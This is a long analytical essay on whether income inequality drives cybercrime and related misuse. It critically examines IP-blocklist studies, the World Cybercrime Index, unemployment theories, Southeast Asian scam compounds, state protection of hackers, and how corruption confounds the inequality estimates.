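Every device on the internet uses an IP address, a number that usually indicates which country the device is in. Security companies publish lists of addresses linked to spam, malware and other attacks, which researchers can count by country. But many of these addresses belong to victims' computers. A criminal can infect thousands of computers and control them remotely as a network called a botnet, usually without the owners noticing. Kigerl (2016), in *Cyber Crime Nation Typologies*, cites an estimate that botnets send 76% of all spam, and acknowledges that the IP addresses in spam therefore show where criminals build their botnets.

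Criminals prefer to infect fast computers with good connections, such as those of universities and companies. Counting addresses may therefore identify countries with good infrastructure rather than countries with many offenders.

*Exploring the global geography of cybercrime and its driving forces* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2023), the most detailed study of this kind, reports a link with inequality. The researchers counted malicious addresses in states and provinces around the world. High-income regions had the most and lower-middle-income regions the fewest. Of 26 possible explanations, the researchers kept 11, including the Gini coefficient, which together accounted for 82% of the variation between regions (R² = 0.82). The Gini coefficient had a stronger effect in upper-middle-income and high-income regions than in poorer ones, and Chen and colleagues concluded that inequality can be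 an important driver of cybercrime in wealthier countries.

The 82% is less impressive than it looks because the outcome is the number of malicious addresses, not the number per person. If criminals infect 1% of the computers in a region with a million computers and 1% in a region with ten million, the second region will have ten times as many malicious addresses, despite the equal infection rate. A model that includes population and infrastructure will predict this difference well. In Chen and colleagues' model, infrastructure brought R² to 0.50, population raised it to 0.60, and education raised it to 0.77. The same variables would probably predict the number of harmless addresses almost as well. The economic, political and cybersecurity variables, including the Gini, together contributed only about 16% of the model's explanatory power.

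The estimate for the Gini has a further problem, because every region in a country has the same national Gini, while population, income, education and infrastructure differ by region. If 20 countries have 50 regions each, there are 1,000 counts of addresses but only 20 Ginis. Treating the regions as independent therefore understates the uncertainty in the estimate. In the worst case, where all the regions in a country are alike, the true standard error is about seven times (√50) the calculated one. Chen and colleagues do not describe any correction for this.

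The United States could also have a large influence on the result for rich countries, because it has 50 states, more inequality than most other rich countries and many data centres. A model of high-income regions could find a strong effect of the Gini simply because American states host many addresses.

Chen and colleagues suggest that well-educated people in unequal countries earn less for their skills and turn to cybercrime to improve their lives. But high inequality can also mean that employers pay skilled people unusually well. The study has no data on skilled people's pay, so it can't distinguish between these situations.

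### What was on the blocklist

The addresses came from the level 1 blocklist of FireHOL, a free firewall tool. The list contained more than 600 million addresses in about 2,900 blocks. IPv4, the older and still most common addressing system, has about 4.3 billion addresses, so the list covered about one in seven of them, which is probably more than criminals were using.

This may be because the list, according to FireHOL, includes "fullbogons", addresses that should never appear on the public internet. Some are reserved for private networks or special technical purposes. Others belong to a regional registry that has not yet assigned them to any internet provider or user. It makes sense for a firewall to block them, because traffic that appears to come from an unused address is probably forged, but nobody is committing crimes from a computer at that address.

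These addresses could make up most of the list. IPv4 reserves about 590 million addresses for special purposes, nearly as many as Chen and colleagues' total. The exact share is uncertain because the list can't always have included all of them. A copy that the blog Rodney Lab downloaded had only 568 million addresses in total.

How much this harms the study depends on how the researchers matched addresses to places. Location databases generally can't assign a private or reserved address to a country, so most of these probably dropped out of the regional counts. Unassigned addresses are a greater concern, because a database may still place them in a country. Chen and colleagues report excluding proxies and other services that hide a user's identity, but they don't mention excluding unassigned addresses.

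Even the addresses that criminals do use are an uneven measure, because part of the list is whole blocks that criminal operations have hijacked or rented. A block of 65,536 addresses counts as much as 65,536 separately infected computers, even if a single gang controls it.

Chen and colleagues also fitted a structural equation model, which groups related variables into broad factors and estimates each factor's effect on the outcome, both directly and through the other factors. The estimated direct effect of technology on cybercrime was 0.61, meaning a rise of one standard deviation in the technology factor goes with a rise of 0.61 standard deviations in malicious addresses. The direct effect was 0.10 for economic factors, 0.03 for social factors, −0.07 for cybersecurity policy and −0.22 for political factors such as the rule of law and control of corruption.

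The 0.10 is for an economic factor that combines the Gini with income, growth, unemployment and poverty, so it doesn't estimate the effect of inequality itself. Chen and colleagues interpret the positive path as a sign that cybercrime rises with economic development. They also describe the paths as causal, but the direction of each one is an assumption built into the model. The data come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether good cybersecurity policy reduces attacks or attacks lead governments to improve their policy.

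Chen and colleagues caution that the addresses in their data may not show where offenders live. Their study is therefore better evidence about where criminals find useful machines than about where inequality leads people to crime.

### Asking the investigators

Bruce and colleagues tried to locate the offenders themselves. Between March and October 2021, they surveyed 92 people who had spent at least five years investigating cybercriminals. They excluded academics and writers who do not track offenders. The survey covered five types of crime:

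- Technical products and services, such as writing malware or selling access to hacked systems.
- Attacks and extortion, including ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.
- Data and identity theft, such as hacking and phishing.
- Scams, such as advance-fee fraud, in which victims pay a fee to receive a larger sum that never arrives.
- Cashing out and money laundering.

For each type of cybercrime, experts could name up to five countries as the most significant sources. They then rated the offenders in each country from 1 to 10 for the impact of their crimes, their professionalism and their technical skill. A country counted as a source if offenders were based there, whatever their nationality. The survey covered only crime for profit, and its instructions excluded state hackers.

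The World Cybercrime Index turns these answers into a score out of 100 for each type of crime:

type score = mean rating × (nominations / 92) × 10

If 23 of the 92 experts name a country for scams, and their ratings average 8 for impact, 6 for professionalism and 7 for skill, the mean rating is 7 and the country's score for scams is 7 × 23/92 × 10 = 17.5. The overall score uses the country's average rating across the five types and divides its total nominations by 460, the number it would have if every expert named it for every type.

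Nominations affect a country's score much more than ratings do. Russia's offenders had an average rating of about 8.8 and Moldova's about 7.4, but Russia's overall score is 23 times as high. The formula implies that experts named Russia about 300 times and Moldova about 16 times. Because an expert could name only five countries for each type of cybercrime, a country that everyone considered the sixth most important source would score zero. The index is therefore good at identifying the leading hubs but poor at distinguishing countries with moderate levels of cybercrime from those with low levels. Experts named 97 of the 197 countries at least once, and the other 100 are tied at zero.

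### The index beside the Gini

The table shows the top 15 countries and their World Bank Gini coefficients, on a 100-point scale, for 2020 or the nearest available year. The World Bank has no figure for North Korea, so the last column ranks the other 14 countries, from most to least unequal.

| Country | Index score | Highest-scoring type of crime | Gini (year) | Gini rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
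| Russia | 58.39 | Technical products | 36.0 (2020) | 7 |
| Ukraine | 36.44 | Technical products | 25.6 (2020) | 13 |
| China | 27.86 | Technical products | 37.1 (2020) | 6 |
| United States | 25.01 | Data theft | 39.7 (2020) | 5 |
| Nigeria | 21.28 | Scams | 35.1 (2018) | 8 |
| Romania | 14.83 | Data theft | 34.6 (2020) | 9 |
| North Korea | 10.61 | Attacks and extortion | None | – |
| United Kingdom | 9.01 | Cashing out | 32.6 (2020) | 11 |
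| Brazil | 8.93 | Technical products | 48.9 (2020) | 2 |
| India | 6.13 | Scams | 34.2 (2021) | 10 |
| Iran | 4.78 | Attacks and extortion | 40.9 (2019) | 4 |
| Belarus | 3.87 | Technical products | 24.4 (2020) | 14 |
| Ghana | 3.58 | Scams | 43.5 (2016) | 3 |
| South Africa | 2.58 | Scams | 63.0 (2014) | 1 |
| Moldova | 2.57 | Technical products | 26.0 (2020) | 12 |

A rank correlation shows whether countries come in the same order on both measures. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse, and the formula is:

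ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of countries and d is a country's index rank minus its inequality rank. Ukraine is second on the index and 13th for inequality, so d is −11 and d² is 121. South Africa is 13th on the index and first for inequality, so d² is 144. The squared differences for all 14 countries add up to 512, so ρ = 1 − 3,072/2,730, or about −0.13.

The more unequal countries on this list therefore scored slightly lower, but the correlation is too weak to mean much. In a random sample of 14 countries, a correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.54 to be statistically significant. Leaving out either Ukraine or South Africa brings this one almost to zero. Revisions to the Ginis are unlikely to matter much. The World Bank's later estimate for India, for 2022, is only 25.5, and using it changes the correlation to −0.11.

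Among the same 14 countries, the rank correlation with the Gini is also weak for individual types of crime, at about 0.11 for scams and −0.19 for technical products. If inequality matters more for crimes that need little skill, scams should have the higher correlation. They do, but the difference is too small to be good evidence.

This comparison can't show that inequality has no effect on cybercrime, because every country on the list has a high level of cybercrime. The list leaves out countries with few cybercriminals, whether very unequal, such as Namibia, or fairly equal, such as Slovenia. If equal countries rarely become hubs, few of them would be in the top 15, but the order within the top 15 would not reveal this. A proper test would use all 197 countries and a method that can handle the 100 tied at zero.

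The index also doesn't adjust for population. China and India each have about 1.4 billion people, while Moldova has fewer than 3 million. Dividing each country's score by its population puts Moldova, Ukraine and Romania at the top, and the rank correlation with the Gini falls to about −0.6. There are two reasons to doubt that this means more equal countries produce more cybercrime. First, scores are capped at 100, so dividing by population makes very large countries look better than they should. Second, a country as small as Moldova can only get onto the list if it has unusually many offenders for its size, while India can get there with a low rate. The smallest countries on the list happen to have very equal incomes, so this selection would push the correlation down even if inequality had no effect.

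### Equal hubs and unequal hubs

Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova are the clearest counterexamples to the claim that inequality predicts cybercrime. Their Gini coefficients were as low as those of the Scandinavian countries, yet all three were among the leading sources of cybercrime, and each had its highest score for technical products.

Under Becker's model of crime, greater equality might make cybercrime more tempting to skilled people in a country with low average income. Suppose average pay is 500 a month in two countries. Programmers earn 800 in the more equal country and 2,000 in the less equal one, and cybercrime against foreigners would bring in 1,500 after allowing for the risk of punishment. Only the programmers in the more equal country would gain by turning to crime.

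This can't fully explain Ukraine and Belarus. Both had successful software industries by 2021, and programmers who worked for foreign clients earned far more than the local average. The three countries also have close linguistic and geographic links with Russia, which tops the index, so their offenders may have learned from or worked with Russian ones.

Brazil and South Africa are much more unequal. Brazil's Gini was about 53 in 2019, before emergency pandemic payments temporarily reduced it. Both countries have very high rates of robbery and murder, but their cybercrime scores are modest for countries of about 210 million and 60 million people. If inequality created a similar motive for all crime, they should have scored higher. Low skill may be one reason they didn't. South Africa scored 7.17 for scams but only 1.20 for technical products, and experts rated its offenders the least skilled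 of the 15.

But the survey may have missed much of the cybercrime in unequal countries. Of the experts who gave their nationality, 39 were from Europe and 27 from North America, but only eight were from Africa and three from South America. Investigators mostly learn about crimes that affect their own clients and citizens, so those in London may not know of a Brazilian gang that robs Brazilian bank customers. Latin America and southern Africa are the most unequal regions in the world, so having few experts from there could hide a link between inequality and cybercrime.

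National loyalty seems to have been a smaller problem. Almost half of the experts named their own country at least once, and Bruce and colleagues found that experts rated their own countries slightly higher as sources of cybercrime than others did, though the pattern was weak. Investigators may also read the same reports and share the same impressions, in which case the 92 answers contain less independent information than they appear to. For example, some experts may have named Nigeria partly because it has been famous for email scams for decades.

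Using technical data instead of expert opinion changes how some countries are classified. Kigerl's 2016 study sorted 190 countries into four groups by their rates of spam, fraud, malware and digital piracy, as well as their GDP and internet use. Hall and Ziemer (2023), in *Cybercrime in Commonwealth West Africa and the Regional Cyber-Criminogenic Framework*, extracted the results for Commonwealth members. India and South Africa were both in the low-cybercrime group, although they are in the top 15 of the expert index. Nigeria and Ghana were among the specialists in advance-fee fraud, as the experts would expect, but so were Barbados, Samoa and Vanuatu. The sources disagree partly because Kigerl used rates, which make small countries more prominent. Neither source is accurate enough to show whether small differences in inequality predict cybercrime.

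### Skilled people without lawful jobs

The usual alternative to inequality as an explanation for cybercrime hubs is a surplus of skilled people who can't find suitable lawful work. Miranda Bruce said in the University of Oxford's *World-first 'Cybercrime Index' ranks countries by cybercrime threat level* that the team behind the index would test this theory, among others, in the next stage of its research. According to Dark Reading's *Nigeria, Romania Ranked Among Top Cybercrime Havens*, the team also planned to compare the index with income inequality, GDP, internet access and corruption. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an analysis. A study by Songsrirote includes income disparity and unemployment among possible influences on the cost of cybercrime in 33 OECD countries, but victims bear that cost, so the study concerns the countries that are targeted, not the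 ones cybercriminals work from.

The theory predicts that cybercrime should be highest where technical skill and unemployment occur together. Skilled people who can find work should become software engineers, while unemployment among people without those skills should lead to other kinds of crime. A fair test therefore has to examine the combination rather than unemployment or education alone.

Existing statistics partly support this. Chen and colleagues report that Kigerl's *Routine Activity Theory and the Determinants of High Cybercrime Countries* (2012) found more spam from countries with higher unemployment and more internet users. According to Hall and Ziemer, Kigerl's work also suggests that high-cybercrime countries tend to have lower GDP, though not the lowest, because the poorest countries lack the necessary equipment and computer skills. Enders and colleagues gave a similar explanation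 for the concentration of terrorism in middle-income countries.

This evidence has the same weakness, because spam shows where infected machines are. A country with high unemployment may have many old computers and pirated programs without security updates. Criminals abroad could easily infect these computers, and the country would send more spam even if none of its unemployed people were involved.

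Separating the types of crime makes the pattern clearer. *Routine activity theory and malware, fraud, and spam at the national level* (Kigerl, 2021) divided 871,146 spam messages from 2012 into fraud, malware and less serious spam, and compared 120 countries. Countries with more internet users per person sent more of all three. Richer countries sent more of the less serious spam but less fraud, and GDP had no clear relation to malware. Of the three, fraud best fits the explanation that people turn to crime because they lack lawful income. Advance-fee fraud requires someone to correspond with the victim, so the sender's address may be a better guide to the offender's location than it is for mass spam.

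Chen and colleagues' results fit only half of the theory. Regions with more education had more malicious addresses, but national unemployment and poverty rates did not help to predict them, and the researchers dropped both from the main model. This does not rule out the other half, because the national unemployment rate covers everyone who is looking for work, so it can be low while graduates struggle to find work, or high because farm labourers have lost their jobs.

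Cho (2016), in *A Crime 2.0*, came closest to testing a combination of conditions. The study covered up to 28 European countries and measured computer skill by the share of people who had ever created a website. In place of unemployment, it used a rating of the rule of law, on the theory that skilled people will start honest businesses where courts protect property and contracts. The model allows the effect of skill to depend on the rating:

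effect of skill = β₁ + β₃ × rule of law

Greater skill was associated with more cybercrime, but the association weakened as the rule of law improved, and it reached zero at a rating of about 2, close to Finland's. Ratings in the sample ranged from −1 to 1.98. If the association falls steadily to zero at 2, it is three times as strong in a country rated −1 as in one rated 1.

Cho measured cybercrime by the share of people who had been victims in the past year, not by where the criminals were, so this result isn't strong support for the idea that institutions determine how people use their skills. Cho argues that much cybercrime is local, because criminals need to know the victims' language and customs. That is plausible for some scams but not for viruses, which spread across borders. People who can build a website may also be more likely to notice that their computer has a virus.

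### Students, clusters and assembly lines

Interviews can show how people became cybercriminals, which national statistics can't. Studies in Nigeria and Ghana often describe educated, computer-literate young people who are frustrated by a lack of opportunities. Hall and Ziemer report that 17.15% of Nigerians with advanced education were unemployed in 2019, the sixth-highest rate in the world. In the anthropologist Jenna Burrell's study of internet cafés in Ghana, an unemployed 21-year-old said that jobs went to people whose relatives already worked for the employer.

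Strain theory predicts offenders like these. But the complaint was about favouritism and a lack of jobs, not the overall spread of incomes. A country could lower its Gini by taxing the rich without fixing either problem. Nigeria's Gini was also lower than that of the United States, though Nigeria's figure comes from a survey of spending rather than income, which makes the country look more equal in the comparison.

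Some offenders did express a grievance about inequality, but it was about inequality between countries or peoples, which a national Gini coefficient doesn't measure. Ghanaian internet fraudsters told researchers that cheating Westerners was repayment for slavery and colonial rule. They may have adopted this argument afterwards to excuse crimes they committed for money. Others excused their fraud by pointing to officials who had stolen public funds.

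The interviews are less representative than one might expect from the number of studies. Hall and Ziemer reviewed research from every region and found interviews with only 98 active or former cybercriminals in total. Most were university students in West Africa, largely because researchers at universities there could reach them easily, and recruiting on campus favors educated offenders. Researchers also seldom interviewed similar students who stayed out of crime, so the studies can't show how much unemployment raises the risk. Five countries had higher graduate unemployment than Nigeria in 2019, and the unemployment theory needs to explain how much cybercrime comes from each of them.

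Romania raises a different difficulty because its cybercrime is highly concentrated. Hall and Ziemer cite fieldwork by Jonathan Lusthaus and Federico Varese that identified a cluster of cybercriminals in Ostroveni, a district of Râmnicu Vâlcea. They list it among studies that found poverty or poor job prospects combined with computer skills. A security specialist at Sophos told Dark Reading that Romania's well-educated population and its links with neighbouring hubs probably contributed. But these conditions exist in many Romanian cities. A cluster may depend more on a few early offenders who succeeded and then taught their friends or hired their neighbours. If so, no national average could predict where it would form.

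In China, interviews suggest that many people in cybercrime need little skill. The University of Oxford's *New paper reveals industrialisation of cybercrime in China* describes research by the sociologist Qiaoyu Luo, who interviewed security professionals, police and former cybercriminals between 2020 and 2022. Different groups steal data, write malware, host websites and launder money, and sell these services to each other. Some workers only swap SIM cards, maintain machines and move them around. Chinese courts decided 282,000 cybercrime cases between 2017 and 2021. Almost 40% involved a charge of cyber fraud, and another 23% a charge of assisting cybercrime.

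This also happens outside China. *The cybercrime industry* (Lusthaus, 2025) draws on almost 250 interviews in 20 countries and describes an industry of coders, entrepreneurs, managers, street criminals and their protectors. The lack of lawful jobs for skilled people can explain why some of the coders joined, but not why the street criminals did.

Inequality could matter more for unskilled cybercrime workers. Someone who swaps SIM cards for a gang has much in common with a burglar, and may be responding to low pay or urgent need, as Becker's model or the desperation threshold describes. A measure of offenders' skill or an index of the most significant sources would give such workers little weight. Organised groups can also choose where to hire. Luo found that Chinese cybercriminals had expanded into other countries, so a country may become a source of cybercrime because foreign organisers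 moved there, whatever its own income distribution.

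## Corruption, weak states and states that attack

Criminal groups that can choose where to work prefer countries where the authorities won't stop them. The quality of government is therefore the main alternative to income inequality as an explanation of where misuse comes from. A government may be too weak to catch offenders. Its officials may protect them, either for money or because the victims are foreign. And a government with enough skilled people may attack other countries itself.

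### Administrative and military capacity

Studies of state capacity and terrorism have reached conflicting results. In *State Capacity and Terrorism*, Hendrix and Young (2014) argue that researchers had combined administrative capacity, the ability to collect information about the population and act on it, with military capacity, the ability to fight a conventional war. A state with good records and working courts can find people who are planning attacks. It can also settle grievances peacefully, because opponents have reason to believe it will keep its promises. But a powerful army makes open rebellion hopeless, so groups already committed to violence may bomb civilians instead.

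Hendrix and Young measured administrative capacity with expert ratings of the bureaucracy and of law and order. They measured military capacity with troop numbers and spending. Their main models cover about 130 countries up to 2007. The table gives the average number of terrorist attacks per country per year.

| Administrative capacity | Weaker military | Stronger military |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 10.2 | 40.2 |
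| Higher | 2.0 | 17.9 |

These averages exaggerate the effect of armies, because populous countries tend to have both larger armies and more attacks. Hendrix and Young therefore adjusted for population, income, democracy, civil war and the previous year's attacks. After these adjustments, a country one standard deviation above average in administrative capacity had 28.3% fewer attacks than an average country. One standard deviation is roughly the gap in administrative capacity between the Philippines in 2006 and France in 2001. One standard deviation more military capacity was associated with 59.8% more attacks, down from 177.5% in a model with few adjustments.

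The evidence on administration is stronger than the evidence on armies. When Hendrix and Young measured administrative capacity by how much of the population takes part in the taxed economy, it was still associated with fewer attacks, though the effect was about half as large. The result for armies disappeared when they used a standard index of national power. They consider that index unsuitable because it includes population and industry. The explanation that weak groups turn to terrorism is also in doubt. IGCC's *Is Terrorism a Weapon of the Weak* describes a study of all rebel organisations from 1970 to 2013 that found virtually no evidence that weaker groups use terrorism more than stronger ones.

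Hendrix and Young illustrate their argument with Russia, whose administrative score fell from 0.30 in 1991 to −0.62 in 1999, on a scale where the average is zero. Its army was still among the most powerful in the world. After Russian forces retook the capital of Chechnya in 2000, Chechen militants increasingly attacked civilians, including at a Moscow theatre in 2002 and a school in Beslan in 2004. But Russia was fighting a separatist war, which might have led to such attacks even if the state had been better administered.

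Terrorism could also damage a state's administration or lead experts to rate it lower. Hendrix and Young checked whether past attacks predicted later changes in capacity and found almost no sign that they did. But civil wars did reduce administrative capacity, so an earlier war can leave a country both violent and badly governed.

The study did not include the Gini coefficient, so it can't show whether capacity accounts for the link between income inequality and terrorism. It included income inequality between ethnic groups, which had no statistically significant relation to attacks in any of four models. Adding it hardly changed the estimates for capacity. The main models have no separate baseline for each country, so they rely heavily on comparisons between countries, as most of the evidence on inequality does.

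A weak state can also become a base for attacks on foreigners. The Houthis began attacking ships in the Red Sea in 2023 from territory they control in Yemen, and Just Security's *Terrorism and the Threat of Weak States* identifies Yemen's weak state as a root cause of their rise.

Policing cybercrime requires more specialised capacity. According to GI-TOC (2025), which researches organised crime, many authorities have outdated computer systems and too few trained staff. Even the British government, which has spent billions on cybersecurity, has such gaps. International organisations can provide some of the missing capacity. In November 2024, for example, Interpol and its African counterpart, Afripol, led an operation across Africa that resulted in more than 1,000 arrests. A general rating of government effectiveness could therefore be a poor guide to a country's ability to catch cybercriminals.

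### How a scam compound works

A scam compound is a guarded site where managers house workers and make them defraud people online. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), describes compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar and neighbouring countries. Some cover more than 500 acres and contain dormitories, supermarkets and casinos behind high walls. The report cites an estimate of at least 300,000 workers from 66 countries. About three-quarters of the compounds are in the Mekong region of Southeast Asia.

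Recruiters offer what appears to be an ordinary job abroad, such as restaurant work, sales or programming. When workers arrive at a compound, managers usually take their passports and give them a quota. The workers then contact strangers and persuade them to send money through fake investments, gambling sites or romances. A Thai survivor had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid being fined, beaten or sold to another compound. The proceeds typically pass through other people's bank accounts into cryptocurrency, and then through brokers back into the banking system.

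AI has made scam operations easier to expand. OHCHR reports that the groups behind them use it to write scripts in several languages, choose targets, create deepfakes and launder money. They also use AI models to search social media for people in financial trouble to recruit with false job offers. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) cites a UN estimate that scams cost people in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand up to $114.1 billion in 2025.

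Theories of why people turn to crime fit the managers better than the workers, because someone who sends fraudulent messages under threat of torture isn't choosing crime over a lawful job. But survivors told OHCHR that some people entered the compounds knowingly because they desperately needed money, as the desperation threshold would predict. In a survey of 19 survivors, 47% had been unemployed or working part-time when recruited. The survivors OHCHR interviewed came from countries as far apart as Bangladesh, South Africa and Syria, so income inequality in Cambodia or Myanmar can't explain why they needed work. Inequality between countries is a better explanation, since it makes a modest salary abroad attractive.

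### Who protects the compounds

Police can easily find a walled scam compound with thousands of workers. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), as quoted by OHCHR, concluded that large scam centres "could not exist without some official complicity". Survivors described immigration officers who guided them to recruiters at the airport, and police who collected payments from managers. Compound operators often knew about raids in advance and hid or moved their workers.

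The protection can begin before a compound opens. Loughlin (2025) explains that investors obtained land, licences and security guarantees through officials, tycoons and military intermediaries. Many of the investors had left China when its government restricted online gambling, and they used casinos and property developments to establish themselves abroad.

In Cambodia, the alleged protectors of online scams include some of the country's richest people. The United States imposed sanctions on Ly Yong Phat, a tycoon and senator, in 2024. The following year it charged Chen Zhi, head of the Prince Holding Group, and seized 127,000 bitcoins worth about $14 billion. Neither sanctions nor charges establish guilt. Cambodia's government set up a commission against online scams in February 2025, and later arrested and deported Chen. An opinion article in The Diplomat (2025) nevertheless accuses Cambodia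 of only pretending to cooperate against an industry that brings it money.

Myanmar's central government does not control parts of the country's border with Thailand. The United States has sanctioned the Karen National Army, a militia that protects scam operators in the border town of Shwe Kokko. UNODC's *Research brief on transnational organized crime* (2026) examines what UNODC calls criminal governance, where criminal groups enforce their own rules instead of the state's. A government in this position may be unable to close scam compounds even if its officials are honest.

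Becker's model of crime helps explain why protection goes to large operations. If a bribe lowers the probability of punishment from p₀ to p₁, an offender gains from paying any amount up to:

(p₀ − p₁) × (g + f)

Here g is the gain from the crime and f is the loss if punished. Suppose a compound earns 10 million a month and would lose 20 million in a successful raid. If protection lowers the monthly risk of a raid from 20% to 2%, it is worth up to 0.18 × (10 million + 20 million), or 5.4 million a month. A lone fraudster who earns 1,000 and risks a penalty of 4,000 would pay no more than 900 for the same reduction in risk. An official can make far more from one compound than from many individual fraudsters. Neither amount depends directly on income inequality in the host country, although badly paid officials may accept smaller bribes.

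Corruption also affects where the compounds are, which complicates comparisons between countries. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, UNODC found that syndicates under pressure moved to places with weak governance and high corruption. A UNODC analyst told Fortune (2026) that raids had destroyed scam centres but that "none of the operations stopped". Suppose six countries have five gangs each, and five of the countries start enforcing the law. If the 25 displaced gangs all move to the sixth country, a researcher will find a strong relation between corruption and scams, though there are still 30 gangs. Places where gangs can work safely probably also increase the total, because they make fraud more profitable.

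Scams can cause corruption as well as result from it. Benedikt Hofmann, UNODC's regional representative, told AsiaNews (2025) that syndicates were distorting and corrupting policymaking. The syndicates have the money to do this. The Diplomat's *UN Report Details Massive Scale of Southeast Asia’s ‘Scamdemic’* (2023) cites an estimate that scam income in one Mekong country equalled about half of its official GDP.

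Income inequality changes too slowly to explain how quickly the scam industry grew. Neither Cambodia nor Myanmar was in the top 15 of the World Cybercrime Index, which used a survey from 2021. Myanmar's military coup that February and the pandemic, which had emptied casinos across the region, fit the timing better. OHCHR lists inequality among the industry's root causes, along with corruption, impunity, weak digital regulation and restrictions on civil society, but does not estimate how much each contributes. Concentrated wealth may still matter, because only very rich people can offer the land and political connections that a large compound needs. Household surveys rarely reach tycoons, so a Gini coefficient based on them would capture little of this.

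### Russia and crime against foreigners

Russia protects some cybercriminals that its police could arrest. Its constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens, so a Russian who blackmails an American hospital is safe from American courts unless he travels abroad. Some ransomware checks a computer's language settings and shuts down if they include Russian or certain other languages of former Soviet countries. Its developers presumably expect more trouble from the police if their victims are local.

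Some offenders also have personal connections to the security services. Britain's National Crime Agency said in 2024 that a former senior officer of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had used his influence to protect the cybercrime group Evil Corp, whose leader was his son-in-law. The agency also said that Russian intelligence had asked the group to attack and spy on NATO countries. SIPRI's *Cyber and digital technologies* observes that the cyber activities of governments and criminals are increasingly hard to tell apart.

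In January 2022, Russia's FSB arrested 14 alleged members of the ransomware group REvil after requests from the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and this cooperation soon ended. The arrests suggest that Russia mainly lacks the will, rather than the ability, to act against such groups. A measure of state capacity could miss this protection, because a police force can be effective at home and still ignore crimes against foreigners.

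Inequality is not needed to explain why people use this protection. In De Courson and Nettle's model, agents with plenty of resources also exploit others when punishment is unlikely. Low pay may help explain why some Russian programmers became criminals, but police in another country with equally low pay could still have arrested them.

### Governments as attackers

In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. A UN panel of experts had already investigated 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks from 2017 to 2023, which together brought in about $3 billion. One UN member state told the panel that such attacks paid for about 40% of the country's weapons of mass destruction programmes.

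Very few North Koreans have internet access, but the government selects children who are good at mathematics, trains them at elite schools and universities, and equips the best of them for hacking. National averages for education and internet access are therefore a poor guide to a state's ability to attack. Income inequality wouldn't explain the thefts these hackers commit, because they act on orders and the government receives most of the money. Sanctions that cut the country off from ordinary trade are a more obvious motive.

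North Korea is unusual in stealing on this scale, and other governments attack for different reasons. According to *Cyber on the Geopolitical Battlefield*, by the US security company Recorded Future, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea account for most reported cyber threat activity. The company also identified at least 20 groups operating from 13 other countries in 2025, which it linked mainly to regional conflicts, domestic surveillance and foreign espionage. Western companies may notice or publish fewer attacks by Western governments. Most experts attribute Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010, to the United States and Israel.

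Inequality could contribute indirectly to attacks by states. The political scientist Frederick Solt found in 2011 that people in more unequal countries expressed more national pride, and argued that governments encourage nationalism to distract citizens from inequality. A nationalist public might support attacks on rivals. But national pride is several steps away from a decision to hack a foreign bank or power station. A few governments also make most of those decisions, so a correlation between inequality and state attacks would depend almost entirely on which countries happen to be rivals.

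Greater state capacity can reduce private attacks while making official ones possible. Suppose a more capable government reduces private attacks launched from its territory from 20 a year to 10, but uses its new skills to carry out 10 attacks itself. A researcher who counted all attacks together would still find 20 and wrongly conclude that capacity had no effect. Researchers need to count private and official attacks separately, which is difficult where governments hire criminals.

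### When to adjust for corruption

Researchers usually adjust for rival explanations, as Krieger and Meierrieks did for corruption in their study of terrorism. Whether the adjusted figure is right depends on whether inequality causes corruption or the reverse.

Suppose a researcher measures inequality, corruption and misuse in many countries, all in standard deviations. A country that is one unit more unequal has 0.30 units more misuse on average, and is also 0.5 units more corrupt. Among countries with the same inequality, each unit of corruption goes with 0.4 units more misuse. The total association of 0.30 then has two parts:

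0.30 = 0.10 + (0.5 × 0.4)

Of the total 0.30, the 0.20 in brackets runs through corruption. If inequality causes corruption, for instance because rich people bribe officials, corruption is a mediator. Raising inequality by one unit would then increase misuse by 0.30, and a researcher who adjusted for corruption would wrongly report an effect of 0.10.

If corruption causes inequality instead, for instance because officials steal money meant for schools, corruption is a confounder. The 0.20 appears only because corruption increases both inequality and misuse. Adjusting for corruption is then correct, and the effect of inequality is 0.10. A government that redistributed income without reducing corruption would reduce misuse by only a third as much as the unadjusted figure suggests.

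The data would look the same in both cases. The correlation would be 0.5 between inequality and corruption, and 0.45 between corruption and misuse (0.40 from corruption itself plus 0.5 × 0.10 through inequality). Data from more countries would make these figures more precise but wouldn't show which way the causation runs.

An intermediate case is also possible. Suppose inequality directly produces half of its association with corruption, and some older condition, such as a history of slavery, produces the other half by increasing both inequality and corruption. The effect of inequality would then be 0.10 + (0.25 × 0.4) = 0.20.

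Corruption is also hard to measure because it is secret, so most indices rely on perceptions. If random error makes up 40% of the variation in an index, adjusting for the index reduces the estimate for inequality to about 0.19, instead of the 0.10 that an error-free index would give. A researcher might then conclude that inequality has a substantial effect of its own, when much of that effect is due to corruption that the index missed.

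A forecaster doesn't need to know whether inequality causes corruption or corruption causes inequality. If they know only a country's Gini, they should use the 0.30. If they also know its level of corruption, they should use 0.10 for inequality and 0.40 for corruption. In this example, corruption is the more useful predictor even if inequality caused it.

### Does inequality breed corruption?

Jong-sung You and Sanjeev Khagram compared 129 countries in 2005 and concluded that inequality increases corruption. They argued that as inequality grows, the rich have more to lose from fair taxes and courts, and more money to spend on influencing them. They also argued that the poor become less able to hold officials to account, and that people come to accept corruption as normal. They estimated that inequality affects corruption at least as much as economic development does.

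To test whether inequality causes corruption, You and Khagram used instruments for inequality that included the share of middle-aged people in the population. Krieger and Meierrieks later used a similar instrument in their study of terrorism, and it has the same weakness here. Rich countries tend to have older populations and have more money to pay judges and auditors well, so age structure may be related to corruption for reasons other than inequality. You and Khagram adjusted for development, but this only addresses the problem to the extent that their measure captures development accurately.

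In a 2016 study of 78 countries, Uslaner and Rothstein found that average years of schooling in 1870 strongly predicted corruption in 2010, even after adjusting for later growth in education, national income and democracy. Corruption in 2010 can't have reduced schooling 140 years earlier. They argue that countries with more equal economies, especially those where many families owned their own farms, were more likely to educate everyone. In their account, mass education gave people the means to resist corrupt officials and a reason to feel loyal to the state.

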